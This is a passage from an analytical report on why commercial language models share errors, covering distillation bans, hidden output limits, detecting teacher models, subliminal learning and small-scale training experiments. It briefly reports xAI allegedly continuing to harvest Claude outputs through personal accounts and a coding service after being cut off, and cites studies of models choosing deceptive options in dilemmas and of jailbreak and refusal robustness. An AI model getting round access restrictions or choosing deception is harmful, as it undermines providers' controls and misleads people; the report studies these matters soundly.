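Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley doubt that these terms would be easy to enforce. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), they argue that copyright probably doesn't protect most model outputs, and that US copyright law may prevent companies from using contracts to create similar protection. OpenAI and Anthropic also assign whatever rights they have in the outputs to the customer, which makes a copyright claim even harder.

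However, a promise can be binding even if it concerns something that copyright doesn't protect. A company could argue that its customer broke an agreement not to use the service in a certain way. Anthropic also assigns its rights only to customers who comply with its terms. No court has settled the question for distillation.

The financial risk to a researcher varies by developer. Anthropic's commercial terms exclude claims for lost profits and generally limit liability to the fees paid over the previous 12 months, so a researcher who had spent $500 in that period would usually owe at most $500. OpenAI has a similar cap, but it can claim lost profits from a customer who breaks its restrictions. Its cap also doesn't apply to "willful misconduct," which might include deliberately training a model on outputs after reading the terms.

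Researchers have more reason to worry about losing access than about being sued, because both companies can suspend an account without going to court. A group that regularly tests commercial models could lose several other studies because of one experiment.

Researchers may be able to train legally on ChatGPT conversations that strangers have published. OpenAI's ban on training doesn't seem to cover these conversations, because a contract normally binds only those who agreed to it, and OpenAI's agreement defines output as the response to a customer's own input. But the strangers asked their own questions, often of different versions of the model. Unless a researcher could find answers from developer B's model to the same questions, the two copies would differ in prompts as well as teacher.

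### From contract terms to hidden limits

In June 2026, Anthropic began using technical measures as well as contracts. Claude Fable 5 came with limits on requests about developing frontier models, and Anthropic didn't tell users when a limit had affected an answer. After criticism, Anthropic replaced the hidden limits with a visible fallback to another model.

This change matters to anyone measuring the model. Suppose Fable 5 answers 64% of a set of questions about machine learning correctly. That is its accuracy if hidden limits affected none of the answers, but if they affected a fifth and made all of those wrong, its accuracy on the rest is 80%. A researcher can't tell which is true without knowing which answers the limits affected, and only visible fallback shows that.

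Hidden limits could also mislead a researcher about why a model answers as it does. If Fable 5 gave vague or incorrect answers about how to train large models, the researcher might conclude that its training corpus lacked good text on the subject. In a distillation experiment, a student model could learn these answers, and the researcher would then wrongly attribute them to the teacher's training.

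SpaceXSI's contract allows it to throttle or block specific inputs and outputs without notice if it reasonably believes a customer has broken its restrictions. The contract doesn't show how often it does this, if at all. A researcher who sends thousands of unusual prompts should still check whether the answers change partway through the study.

### Distillation that developers don't disclose

Bans on distillation give companies a reason to hide it, since a developer that says it trained on a competitor's outputs could be admitting to a breach of contract. Besides preventing outsiders from running the experiment, the bans therefore make it harder for them to learn which commercial models were already distilled.

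If Birch and Cedar both secretly train on Alder's outputs, this hidden common cause may lead their models to make the same mistakes, even though neither company has used the other's data. A regulator who made them use different data suppliers might see no improvement.

Developers have repeatedly accused each other of training on their models' outputs. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had seen evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. DeepSeek later responded in material accompanying its *Nature* paper on R1. It said it had not deliberately included OpenAI's outputs in the final phase of V3's pretraining, but that the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. If so, some distillation can happen without a developer intending it.

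In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Even if these figures are right, they don't show how many of the exchanges the companies trained on or how much difference the training made.

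The clearest admission comes from xAI, an American company. According to Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026), Elon Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI in April 2026 that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent. TechRound, citing the *New York Times*, reports that he said xAI had "partly" used OpenAI's technology to train its own models, and that AI companies generally distil one another's models. He also defended using other AIs to "validate" one's own as standard practice. Checking a model's answers against a competitor's isn't necessarily distillation, but it comes close if the developer then trains on the answers that pass.

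xAI also faces an allegation about Claude. According to WinBuzzer's *xAI Reportedly Used Workaround to Train Grok With Claude Output* (2026), it lost access to Claude in January 2026 and may have continued to collect outputs through personal accounts and Blackbox AI, a coding service. This is a much weaker basis for saying that Grok learned from Claude than Musk's testimony is for OpenAI's models.

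### How well outsiders can detect a teacher

Anthropic could look for distillation in its own account records. Outsiders usually have only the suspected student model's answers, and those can mislead. For example, users noticed that DeepSeek's V3 sometimes called itself ChatGPT. That could come from deliberate distillation, but V3 could also have learned it from the many ChatGPT conversations copied onto the web in which the assistant gives its name.

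Writing style gives further evidence of which teacher a student model was trained on. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), Sun, Yin and colleagues trained a classifier to tell which of five assistants had written a reply, and it was right 97.1% of the time. Identifying a student's teacher is harder, because the student also keeps habits from its base model and other training. In *Who Taught You That?* (2025), Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues attempted this and found that shared phrases were an unreliable guide to the teacher, while shared grammatical patterns worked better. Their method chooses from a list of candidate teachers, so it can't identify one that isn't on the list.

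A developer could make training on its outputs much easier to detect by watermarking those outputs, which means slightly favouring certain words in a pattern that software can later find. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), Sander, Fernandez and colleagues detected this pattern in open-weight models trained on another model's outputs, even when only 5% of the training text was watermarked. An outsider could use this method only if the developer watermarked its outputs and shared the means of detecting the watermark.

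Shared mistakes are another possible clue that one model was distilled from another, but a researcher who is trying to explain those mistakes needs separate evidence of distillation. If the researcher treats agreement on many wrong answers as proof of distillation, then distillation will seem to explain the agreement whatever its actual cause.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Even a complete record of a teacher model's outputs might not show what a student model learned from them. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues told a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 nano, that it loved owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They filtered the results so that only numbers remained, then fine-tuned another copy of the same model on them. Asked for its favourite animal, the copy chose owls more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before fine-tuning.

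The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. The exception was GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which the researchers understood to have started from the same initial parameters. This suggests that the numbers don't contain information about owls that every model can use.

A simplified calculation shows why a shared starting point matters. Let both models start with parameters $\theta$, and let the teacher then change by a small amount $\delta$. On some input, its outputs change by about $J\delta$, where $J$ describes how sensitive the outputs are to each parameter. If the student takes one small step toward matching the teacher, its parameters change by

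$$\Delta = \eta J^{\top} J\delta$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

$$\delta^{\top}\Delta = \eta\,\lVert J\delta\rVert^2 \geq 0$$

The overlap can't be negative, whatever the input. The student therefore tends to move in the same direction as the teacher, even when it trains on lists of numbers. If the models start with different parameters, the gap between their outputs is no longer just $J\delta$, so the argument fails.

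Models from different companies usually have different base models, so a student is more likely to pick up a teacher's errors from text that contains them. Among the many fine-tuned versions of Qwen or Llama, a student might also pick up a teacher's tendencies from text on unrelated subjects. Cloud and colleagues didn't measure shared factual errors, so it is unknown how much this adds to agreement between models on a test.

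A shared base model affects how to design the distillation experiment. If the student shares a base model with teacher A but not with teacher B, it could move closer to A for a reason unrelated to the quality or content of A's answers. OpenAI's fine-tuning exception makes this hard to avoid, because it permits students that are OpenAI models and may share a base with their teacher.

### Using open-weight teachers

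Researchers can legally run much of the experiment with open-weight models. DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that explicitly allows distillation. Not every open-weight licence does. xAI (2025) allows research use of Grok 2 but prohibits using its outputs to train general-purpose models, except for permitted fine-tuning of xAI's own models.

Tian, Ji and colleagues came close to the ideal design in *Not All Correct Answers Are Equal* (2025). They gave the same 1.89 million queries to three open-weight reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and AM-Thinking-v1, and kept the answers that passed verification. They then trained a separate copy of one base model, Qwen 2.5 with 32 billion parameters, on each model's answers. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition, the copy trained on AM-Thinking-v1's answers scored 84.3%, against 79.4% for Qwen3's and 70.9%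 for R1's.

The choice of teacher clearly made a difference, but AM-Thinking-v1 was the only teacher built on the same base model as the students, Qwen 2.5 32B, so its answers may have been easier for them to learn from. This explanation fits Tian and colleagues' finding that its data had lower perplexity, meaning that the text was more predictable to a language model. Repeating the experiment with an unrelated base model would help separate the effect of the teacher's quality from that of its relationship to the student.

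The study also can't show how errors spread, because it measured accuracy, not agreement on wrong answers. Verification removed many of the mistakes students could have copied. To study shared errors, a researcher would keep the teachers' wrong answers in one version of the training data and remove them from another. If students trained on the second version resembled their teachers less, copied mistakes would explain part of the agreement.

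OLMo 2 would be an obvious student, since its corpus is public and it doesn't share a base with R1 or Qwen3. Training it on their outputs could give a good estimate of how much distillation from those two teachers changes a student's errors. Applying that estimate to GPT or Claude would require assuming that closed teachers have a similar effect. They may not, partly because their developers often hide the full reasoning that open-weight models reveal, so a student would learn from different text. The open-weight teachers may also have learned from closed ones. If R1 picked up some of its mistakes from ChatGPT's answers on the web, a student trained on R1's outputs could inherit those mistakes even if its developer never used ChatGPT.

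## Missing counterfactual models and what small training experiments show

The distillation experiment is affordable because every student starts from a base model that somebody else paid for. To find out what the pretraining corpus contributes to shared errors, a researcher would have to pretrain several new models on each corpus, each with a different seed. Academic groups do this with small models, but no developer is known to have retrained a model at the scale of GPT, Claude or Gemini with a different corpus or seed just to learn what would change.

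### The price of one more run

Researchers estimate the cost of pretraining with a simple rule:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

$C$ is the number of arithmetic operations, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. For each token, the network does about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make its prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust that parameter.

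Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens therefore takes about $6 \times 10^{20}$ operations. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, estimated in 2025 that training xAI's Grok 4 took about $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations, roughly 830,000 times as many. This is the largest published estimate for any model.

An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, performs at most about $10^{15}$ operations a second, and a well-run training job might average 40% of that. At that rate, training another Grok 4 would take about 350 million chip-hours, or $700 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. The price and the 40% are both rough guesses. A modest comparison of two corpora, with three seeds each, needs six models. One already exists, so the other five would cost about $3.5 billion.

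A developer with that much spare computing power would probably rather train a better model. It can also get much of what it needs from small experiments, by training small models on several corpora, then training one full-size model on the corpus that worked best. But as *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) points out, the developer never trains a full-size model on the rejected corpora, so it can't check whether the small experiments picked the right corpus.

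Small models make far more ambitious experiments possible. Testing all 32 combinations of five factors, with three seeds each, would take 96 runs. If each run trained a model of at most 1 billion parameters on at most 100 billion tokens, all 96 would take less than one eight-thousandth of the computation used to train Grok 4.

### Twenty-five corpora with three seeds each

DataDecide is the best public example of how to design such an experiment for training data. Magnusson and colleagues pretrained models on 25 data recipes, each a source corpus with a particular choice of filtering, mixing and removal of duplicates. Some recipes differ in a single ingredient. For example, one recipe uses the full Dolma 1.7 corpus, another excludes its code, and another excludes its Reddit posts. Other recipes combine Dolma with the DCLM corpus, which makes up 25%, 50% or 75% of the mix.

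They trained models on each recipe at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three seeds per size, for a total of 1,050 models. Each model was trained on 100 tokens per parameter. A fixed procedure set the learning rate and batch size from the model's size, which reduced the risk that badly chosen settings would make a good corpus look bad. Only the largest models have three complete runs, because the second and third runs at smaller sizes stopped early. The project used about 820,000 H100 hours, which would cost roughly $1.6 million at the same $2 an hour.

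Magnusson and colleagues tested how well small models predict which corpus is best for a larger one. They scored the models on ten multiple-choice tests and compared the corpora two at a time. The ranking at 150 million parameters correctly predicted the better corpus at 1 billion in about 80% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. By the compute rule, a 150-million-parameter run takes about 2% as much computation as a 1-billion-parameter one. They also tried eight ways of extrapolating from several model sizes, and none gave better decisions than the single-size ranking for the same amount of computation.

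Like Tian, Ji and colleagues' comparison of three teachers, DataDecide measured accuracy but not agreement on wrong answers. Its models and corpora are public, so other researchers could measure that agreement without new pretraining. The 75 finished models with 1 billion parameters form 75 pairs with the same recipe and 2,700 pairs with different recipes. Researchers could ask them all the same questions, calculate each pair's corpus overlap, and see how much agreement rises with overlap. The mixtures of Dolma and DCLM would be especially useful because they change the overlap in known steps while everything else stays the same.

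But many of the 25 recipes are variants of the same few corpora, so these pairs, like those in the leaderboard data, would be far from independent.

### What a seed changes

Suppose that the $r$-th training run of developer $j$ would get the score

$$Y_{jr} = \mu + \delta_j + \varepsilon_{jr}$$

where $\mu$ is the average over all developers, $\delta_j$ is what the developer's choices add, and $\varepsilon_{jr}$ is the luck of that run. With one run each, the difference between Alder's model and Birch's is

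$$(\delta_A - \delta_B) + (\varepsilon_A - \varepsilon_B)$$

and no analysis of the two models can separate the brackets.

Magnusson and colleagues found that accuracy at 1 billion parameters had a standard deviation of up to 2 points between random seeds for some recipes on most tasks. At 2 points, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 2.8 points. If Alder's and Birch's recipes were equally good, their models' scores would still differ by 4 points or more about 16% of the time. If each developer trained three models and averaged their scores, this would happen between 1% and 2% of the time. Larger models may vary less, but nobody can measure this for a model that has been trained only once.

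Some runs may also be outliers, which a standard deviation describes badly. *PolyPythias* (2025), by van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, examines stability and outliers across fifty pretraining runs. A researcher with that many runs can recognise an outlier, but one who has only a single run from each developer could mistake it for that developer's style.

Seeds matter even more for studying agreement. The effect of a shared corpus depends on $W(d,d)$, the agreement between two models that both trained on corpus $d$. If the two also shared a seed and everything else, they would be the same model and agree on every question. A useful value of $W(d,d)$ must therefore come from two runs with different seeds, and it shows how alike models become when they share everything else. Suppose Alder's and Birch's models give the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions they both miss. The companies'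 different choices hardly matter if two runs of Alder's own recipe would agree on 62% of such questions, but they matter a great deal if the two runs would agree on 85%.

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) found that models' refusal patterns correlated at 0.984 within one pretraining run, 0.811 across runs on the same data, and 0.779 across runs on different data.

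If wrong answers behave similarly, Kim and colleagues' company coefficient would include luck from a shared training run as if it were an effect of the company. Two models from one company often descend from the same base model, and therefore from the same run.

### Shared components in older systems

Bommasani and colleagues ran some of the first controlled experiments on this question, before ChatGPT existed. They tested what they called the component-sharing hypothesis, that systems built from the same parts will fail the same people more often. They measured this with the ratio of actual to expected joint failures described earlier.

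Bommasani and colleagues found support for the hypothesis when models shared training data. On three datasets used to study fairness, sharing training data reliably made joint failures more common. The effect was generally larger for individuals than for racial groups, so a study that looked only at group averages could have missed much of it.

Sharing a base model gave mixed results, which surprised the researchers. They adapted CLIP, an image model, and RoBERTa, a text model, to several tasks each. Linear probing, which leaves the base model unchanged and trains only a simple classifier on top, consistently produced more joint failures than fine-tuning, which also adjusts the base model. This may be because fine-tuning lets each system move away from the features it shares with the others.

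These systems choose among a few labels and are much smaller than current assistants, so the size of the effects probably doesn't carry over.

### Where similar answers begin

A more recent experiment suggests that adaptation has less influence. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) studied why assistants give such repetitive answers to open-ended requests. They compared versions of the Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 models saved after each stage of post-training: instruction tuning, preference training on ranked answers, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. They had each version answer 100 requests 50 times each, then measured how similar in meaning the 50 answers to each request were.

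After instruction tuning, answers to most requests were already very similar, and the two later stages made them only slightly more so. The result was much the same for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and those with 32 or 70 billion. Nearly the same requests produced the most uniform answers at each stage.

This leaves open whether instruction tuning creates the similarity or reveals something the base model had already learned. Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 3.1 base model with 8 billion parameters on about 1,000 examples and asked it for metaphors on five topics. They then repeated the training with one extra metaphor per topic. If that metaphor used the model's most common image for the topic, such as time as a river, the image appeared in 48% to 92% of answers. If it used the sixth most common, the image appeared in 1% to 12%. When the extra metaphor compared the topic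 to food, such as time to a sandwich, the model didn't pick up the comparison at all.

Fortier and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning can reveal and amplify such preferences but not introduce them. That seems too strong, because in a further test the model did learn an implausible metaphor for time after seeing it five to seven times, and commercial post-training uses far more examples than this experiment. The result better supports the narrower claim that a single odd example has little effect.

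The part of the study most directly relevant to agreement between developers uses three base models. Fortier and colleagues gave each model the start of a helpful reply and let it complete the metaphor. The table shows each model's most common image.

| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | river, 87% | thief, 85% | thief, 76% |
| Doubt | shadow, 51% | shadow, 30% | shadow, 37% |
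| Language | bridge, 21% | bridge, 56% | bridge, 43% |
| Hope | light, 33% | candle, 29% | lighthouse, 34% |
| Nostalgia | time machine, 30% | blanket, 31% | ghost, 16% |

Models from three developers have the same favourite for doubt and for language before any of the usual post-training, so post-training can't be necessary for this kind of agreement.

The table also shows that repetition within one model differs from agreement between models. On the topic of time, an answer from OLMo and one from Qwen will match in at least 65% of pairs, because both models usually say "thief". Llama is just as repetitive, but its answers can match OLMo's in at most 24% of pairs. Most of the study measures repetition within a model, so its finding that later stages add little repetition doesn't show that they add little agreement between companies' models.

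Even for the three base models, the cause could be a shared corpus, web pages written by other assistants, or "time is a thief" being a cliché in English. Fortier and colleagues didn't analyse the corpora in detail, and a preliminary check suggested that a metaphor's frequency in the corpus doesn't by itself predict whether it is a favourite. Metaphors also aren't right or wrong, so factual errors may spread differently.

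### Different pretraining with identical post-training

Another way to separate the stages is to change pretraining and then apply the same post-training to every version. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) did this in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, using 3-billion-parameter models trained on 500 billion tokens. In about 10% of the training documents, they inserted short comments in which an imagined assistant judged the text by a written list of values. The comments appeared throughout pretraining for one version, only in the final stage for another, and not at all for a third. The first two versions were trained on the same tokens overall, so they differed only in timing.

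All the versions then learned from the same 300,000 conversations. Minder and colleagues tested them on moral dilemmas, some of which included a risky option such as deceiving people. The version with comments throughout chose the risky option 18 points less often than the version without comments and 19 points less often than the version given them late.

The small models trained with early comments also ranked truthfulness and justice highest, while those trained without them favoured learning and creativity. The rankings of the models with early comments correlate strongly with those of large commercial assistants. A change to pretraining alone had made models from different developers more alike, at least in their stated priorities.

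In a further test, Minder and colleagues removed from the post-training data every conversation that cited a particular rule. On average, the model with early comments still cited the missing rule 21% as often as it normally would, while the model without comments never cited it. Since the rule appeared nowhere in post-training, those citations must have come from pretraining. Nobody can trace a commercial model's behavior to its source nearly as clearly. Islam and Zaman argue from the study that documenting later training can't replace an account of how a developer made the base model.

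Post-training mattered too. The early comments helped much less on the dilemmas when the post-training conversations used ordinary assistant answers instead of being written in the same manner as the comments. Pretraining and post-training interact here, as in the case of Alder and Birch, so there is no single correct figure for how much of the behaviour is due to each.

Each version comes from one seed, so part of the 19 points could be luck, although similar gains on other tests make it unlikely that luck explains all 19. A Qwen model wrote both the comments and the post-training answers, so adding the comments changed the corpus and introduced a teacher at the same time. The comparison between early and late comments avoids this problem because both versions had the same teacher.

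Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, changed a much smaller part of pretraining. They made six copies of a partly trained OLMo 2 model with 1 billion parameters. Each copy trained on another 500 million tokens from a single kind of source, such as ordinary web pages, mathematics or discussions of safety, and then went through identical post-training.

After instruction tuning, the copies scored within about one point of each other on following instructions, refusing harmful requests and general ability. Preference training, the next stage, made them refuse less often. The refusal rate fell by 32 points for the copy that had finished on web pages and by 24 points for the one that had finished on safety text. Across three post-training seeds, the difference was 8.2 points with a standard deviation of 0.9. The other four copies gained little or no protection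 against the drop, and the safety text had to come last to have this effect.

So two models can behave alike after one stage of training and differ after the next, because of training data that no test had revealed. If an outsider found that two base models answered questions similarly, they couldn't assume that the models would still be alike after the same post-training.

Both studies show that text near the end of pretraining can protect refusals. In Minder and colleagues' tests, comments in the final stage worked at least as well as early ones against attempts to extract harmful answers, but only early comments helped with choices in moral dilemmas. Whether pretraining or post-training causes a behaviour therefore depends on the behaviour, and neither study measured shared factual errors.

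Lu and colleagues' results are also in some tension with those of Fortier and colleagues, who found that preference training changes little. But Fortier and colleagues measured how much a model repeats itself, and a stage of training could easily leave that unchanged while changing how often the model refuses, which is what Lu and colleagues measured.

### TinyLlama and Llama-3.2-1B

TinyLlama and Llama-3.2-1B look like a natural test of distillation. Both have about 1 billion parameters and a similar architecture. TinyLlama's developers trained it from scratch on public text, while Meta used larger Llama models as teachers for Llama-3.2-1B.

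*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) included both in a study of 14 small models. Vicidomini recorded the models' internal states as they read pairs of sentences that differed in one word, one true and one false, and looked for the direction in which the states differed. He then compared how these directions were arranged for different categories of fact. The arrangements were similar in all 91 pairs of models, with an average correlation of 0.80 after he adjusted for measurement error.

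Vicidomini's prediction that shared teachers would explain the similarity failed. Two models without a teacher fitted the common arrangement better than either family of distilled models. Models can therefore develop similar internal structure without distillation, though the study doesn't show that distillation has no effect.

TinyLlama and Llama-3.2-1B themselves give a mixed picture:

| | TinyLlama | Llama-3.2-1B |
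|---|---|---|
| Layers | 22 | 16 |
| Factual prompts completed correctly | 31% | 36% |
| True statement ranked above false, using the full internal state | 83% | 83% |
| The same, using a single direction | 75% | 69% |

The first percentage comes from 200 prompts, so the 5-point gap could be chance. The last row shows a clearer difference, but it could come from the models' different corpora, depths or tokenizers rather than from whether they had a teacher. A comparison between two commercial models has the same defect, even though these models are small and anybody can download them. To isolate the teacher's effect, somebody would need to train TinyLlama's recipe twice, once with a teacher and once without.

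Vicidomini's study is also by one independent researcher and concerns models' internal states, not their answers. Two models could organise facts in similar ways and still get different facts wrong.

### How well small results predict large ones

Small models are a reliable guide to large ones for some quantities, such as prediction error, which follows scaling laws. Biderman and colleagues describe recent success with some benchmark scores too, but say that biases, robustness and safety-related behaviour remain a challenge. If small models were reliable more generally, researchers could find the causes of shared errors at 1 billion parameters and assume that the same causes operate in GPT or Claude, and the missing frontier runs wouldn't matter much.

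The experiments above give a similarly uneven record.

| Finding | Scales compared | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two corpora gives higher accuracy | 150 million to 1 billion parameters | Same winner in about 80% of comparisons |
| Answers already repetitive after instruction tuning | 7–8 billion to 32–70 billion parameters | Held |
| Early comments beat late ones on following written rules | 1.7 billion to 3 billion parameters | Gain stayed about the same |
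| Early comments beat late ones on moral dilemmas | 1.7 billion to 3 billion parameters | Gain rose from 4 to 19 points |
| Safety text at the end of pretraining protects refusals | After 49 billion or 4 trillion earlier tokens | Almost disappeared |

The fourth row shows how a negative result from a small experiment can mislead. At the smaller scale, Minder and colleagues' models all performed similarly on the dilemmas and had similar priorities. A team that stopped there could have concluded that the timing of the comments made little difference to a model's values. The larger run used about nine times as much computation as the smaller one, and Grok 4 used more than 50,000 times as much as the larger run. Two runs so close in scale can't show whether the gain would keep growing, level off or vanish.

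Small experiments can also exaggerate effects. When Lu and colleagues started from an early checkpoint, their 500 million tokens of safety text made up about 1% of everything the model had been trained on. When they started from a checkpoint already trained on 4 trillion tokens, the same text made up about 0.01%, and its effect was close to zero. Keeping the share at 1% would have required about 40 billion tokens. Effects may depend on the share of training data rather than the amount, but the experiment doesn't show that a 1% share would have worked equally well at the later checkpoint.

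Memorisation may also be hard to study with small models. Biderman and colleagues cite earlier work in which a partly trained large model was a better predictor of what the finished model would memorise than fully trained small models were. If shared errors come from memorised false claims, small models may be a poor guide to which false claims large models memorise.

Errors also change as models improve. A 1-billion-parameter model gets many hard questions wrong because it never learned the relevant facts. A frontier model knows most of those facts, and more of its remaining errors may come from popular misconceptions or faulty answer keys. Even a perfect experiment on small models could therefore explain a kind of error that large models rarely make. Kim et al. and Goel et al. both found that more capable models are more alike, which suggests that the mix of causes behind errors could change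 with scale.

A researcher can reduce this problem by choosing questions that small models mostly answer correctly, and by repeating the experiment at several model sizes and reporting the trend. If sharing a corpus raised agreement by 5 points at 150 million parameters, 8 points at 1 billion and 11 points at 7 billion, the researcher could be fairly confident that larger models would show some effect, but not how large it would be.

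Experiments on small models can show that a cause can produce agreement, and sometimes which of two causes is stronger under the conditions tested. They can't show what share of the agreement between GPT and Claude comes from each cause, because that also depends on how much the two companies' corpora, teachers and post-training have in common.

### Models trained largely by reinforcement learning

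All of these experiments put most of their computation into pretraining. Minder and colleagues note that some developers now use about as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, and they don't know whether the effects they found would persist after that much reinforcement learning. The compute rule is also less useful for reinforcement learning, because the model has to generate answers before it can learn from them. Generation adds about two operations per parameter for every token, including tokens in answers the developer discards.

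Reinforcement learning could make seeds more important. Two models pretrained on the same corpus learn from the same text, whatever their seeds. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own answers, so a trick it happens to find early may shape what it learns afterward. But many developers reward correct answers to similar mathematics and programming problems, which could push their models toward the same methods and perhaps the same blind spots.

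There is little evidence so far. In Fortier and colleagues' study, reinforcement learning made answers only slightly more repetitive, but it came at the end of open training recipes, after earlier stages had already produced most of the change. Lu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach two copies of their model to find greatest common divisors. Both learned the task equally well, but the copy whose pretraining had ended with safety text again lost far less of its tendency to refuse. An effect of pretraining therefore survived reinforcement learning, though in a small model that practised one narrow skill.

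DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a more realistic case, because it differs from V3's base model only in its reinforcement learning. But it is one run from one base model, so nobody can tell whether its new errors come from reinforcement learning in general or from chance in that run.

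## What published information would make attribution possible

How much a common cause contributes to the agreement between two commercial models depends on how strong its effect is and how much of it they share. For the training corpus, the simplest version is

$$\text{contribution} \approx \beta_d \times O(A,B)$$

where $O(A,B)$ is the corpus overlap and $\beta_d$ is the difference in agreement between models with identical corpora and models with no text in common. Suppose experiments put $\beta_d$ at 20 points, and suppose the effect grows in proportion to overlap and is as strong in large models as in small ones. Shared text then adds 3 points to the agreement between Alder's and Birch's models, whose training data overlaps by 15%. It adds 15 points for Alder's and Cedar's, whose data overlaps by 75%. Outsiders can estimate $\beta_d$ by experiment, but only the developers can supply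 the overlap.

### Six disclosures

Corpus overlap is one of six kinds of information that would help. The last row of the table covers internal ablations, experiments in which a developer trains a model with one ingredient removed.

| Disclosure | Causal question | Who publishes it now | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus composition and overlap | Does agreement rise with shared text? | Fully open projects publish the corpus; no large commercial developer publishes overlap with a rival | Reveals the data mix; invites copyright claims |
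| Lineage and teachers | Did an error arrive through a common base or teacher? | Most makers of fine-tunes name the base; OpenAI names some teachers, Anthropic none | May amount to admitting a breach of contract |
| Training compute and size | Do two models agree only because they are similarly capable? | Many open-weight developers give size; few give a full account of compute | Reveals how efficiently the developer trains |
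| Post-training data and vendors | Do common examples or raters produce common habits? | The Allen Institute publishes its data; large developers mention vendors without naming them | Reveals the recipe; may breach vendor contracts |
| Change log for each version | Which changes could explain a difference between releases? | OpenAI and Anthropic, mostly after something went wrong | Staff time and some embarrassment |
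| Internal ablations | What happens without this ingredient? | Mainly open projects, on small models | Gives rivals the results of expensive experiments |

Training compute should be among the easier items to publish, since outsiders already estimate it. But Wan and colleagues note that AI21 Labs, one of the more open companies, disclosed its compute in 2024 and stopped in 2025. Only two of the 41 entries that Islam and Zaman audited sufficiently described the compute used in the final training run.

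A useful change log has to record changes to the model, but existing ones often record corrections to the documentation. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 corrects a statement about ARC-AGI-1, an older set of puzzles. Anthropic had reported training only on the public training puzzles, but it had trained on a reshuffled mix that included the public test puzzles. (The scores came from other puzzles that weren't used in training.) The correction helps anyone studying contamination, but it doesn't show what changed between Opus 4.5 and the model before it. Islam and Zaman recommend that developers state, for each release, which earlier descriptions of pretraining still apply and which don't. This would take little work, and it would let readers distinguish a procedure that hasn't changed from one that the developer didn't report.

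Ablation results are probably the most valuable information and the hardest to get. Before releasing the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, OpenAI tested the individual changes but told the public only that each had looked beneficial.

### Five documented developers

In a hypothetical case, Alder, Birch, Cedar and two more developers, Dogwood and Elm, publish everything about their models, which differ in six factors. The last column shows how often each model gives the popular wrong answer on a set of questions.

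| | Licensed books | New architecture | Larger scale | Teacher | Outside vendor | Long reinforcement learning | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | no | no | no | no | no | no | 30% |
| Birch | yes | yes | no | no | no | no | 24% |
| Cedar | no | no | yes | yes | no | no | 26% |
| Dogwood | no | no | no | no | yes | yes | 20% |
| Elm | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | 24% |

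The disclosures have turned hidden confounders into measured ones. Somebody who had credited Birch's 24% to its licensed books can now see that Birch also uses a different architecture. But the analyst still can't say which of the two was responsible. Here are two explanations, in points added to Alder's 30%:

| Factor | First explanation | Second explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed books | −6 | 0 |
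| New architecture | 0 | −6 |
| Larger scale | 0 | −4 |
| Teacher | −4 | 0 |
| Outside vendor | 0 | −2 |
| Long reinforcement learning | −10 | −8 |

Both reproduce all five scores exactly but differ on every factor, because five scores cannot determine seven unknowns (a baseline and six effects). Interactions between the factors would add more unknowns.

Agreement between models provides more data, because five models form ten pairs. Ten agreement values are enough to estimate a baseline and six factor effects if sharing a factor always adds the same amount of agreement. However, some models agree more with every other model, for example because they are more accurate. Replacing the common baseline with a separate term for each model gives 11 unknowns, too many to estimate from ten values. An analyst could use a single coefficient for accuracy instead, but would then have to assume that the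 models differ in no other way that affects their overall agreement.

The documentation shows that the most informative missing model would be Birch's model retrained without the licensed books. The first explanation predicts that this model would score 30%, and the second predicts 24%, so one run would decide between them, though it would not rule out every other explanation. If Birch has already run this ablation internally, publishing the result would help more than any further description of the five released models, because ablations are the only item in the list of six that adds variation.

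### What complete disclosure has allowed

Outsiders can also create the variation themselves if a developer publishes enough. The Allen Institute's OLMo 3, the Swiss AI Initiative's Apertus, and Marin, an open project that began at Stanford, disclose nearly everything. Islam and Zaman credited all three with releasing their training code and making their data replicable.

When a training corpus is open, researchers can search it for the source of an error. The Allen Institute's OLMoTrace tool finds passages in the training data that match a model's answer word for word. If an OLMo model gives the wrong date for a treaty, anyone can check whether the same wording appears in its training text. A match doesn't prove that the passage caused the error, but researchers can test that by removing the passage in an experiment.

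Banaei et al. and Lu et al. have already changed OLMo 2's training text in experiments. Both groups started from published material and made models that the Allen Institute had never trained. Even a detailed description of GPT or Claude would not allow this without the data, the code and, in practice, a checkpoint from partway through training.

Marin's reports come closest to a change log for pretraining. Its retrospective on the 8-billion-parameter model describes changes to the data mix partway through the run.

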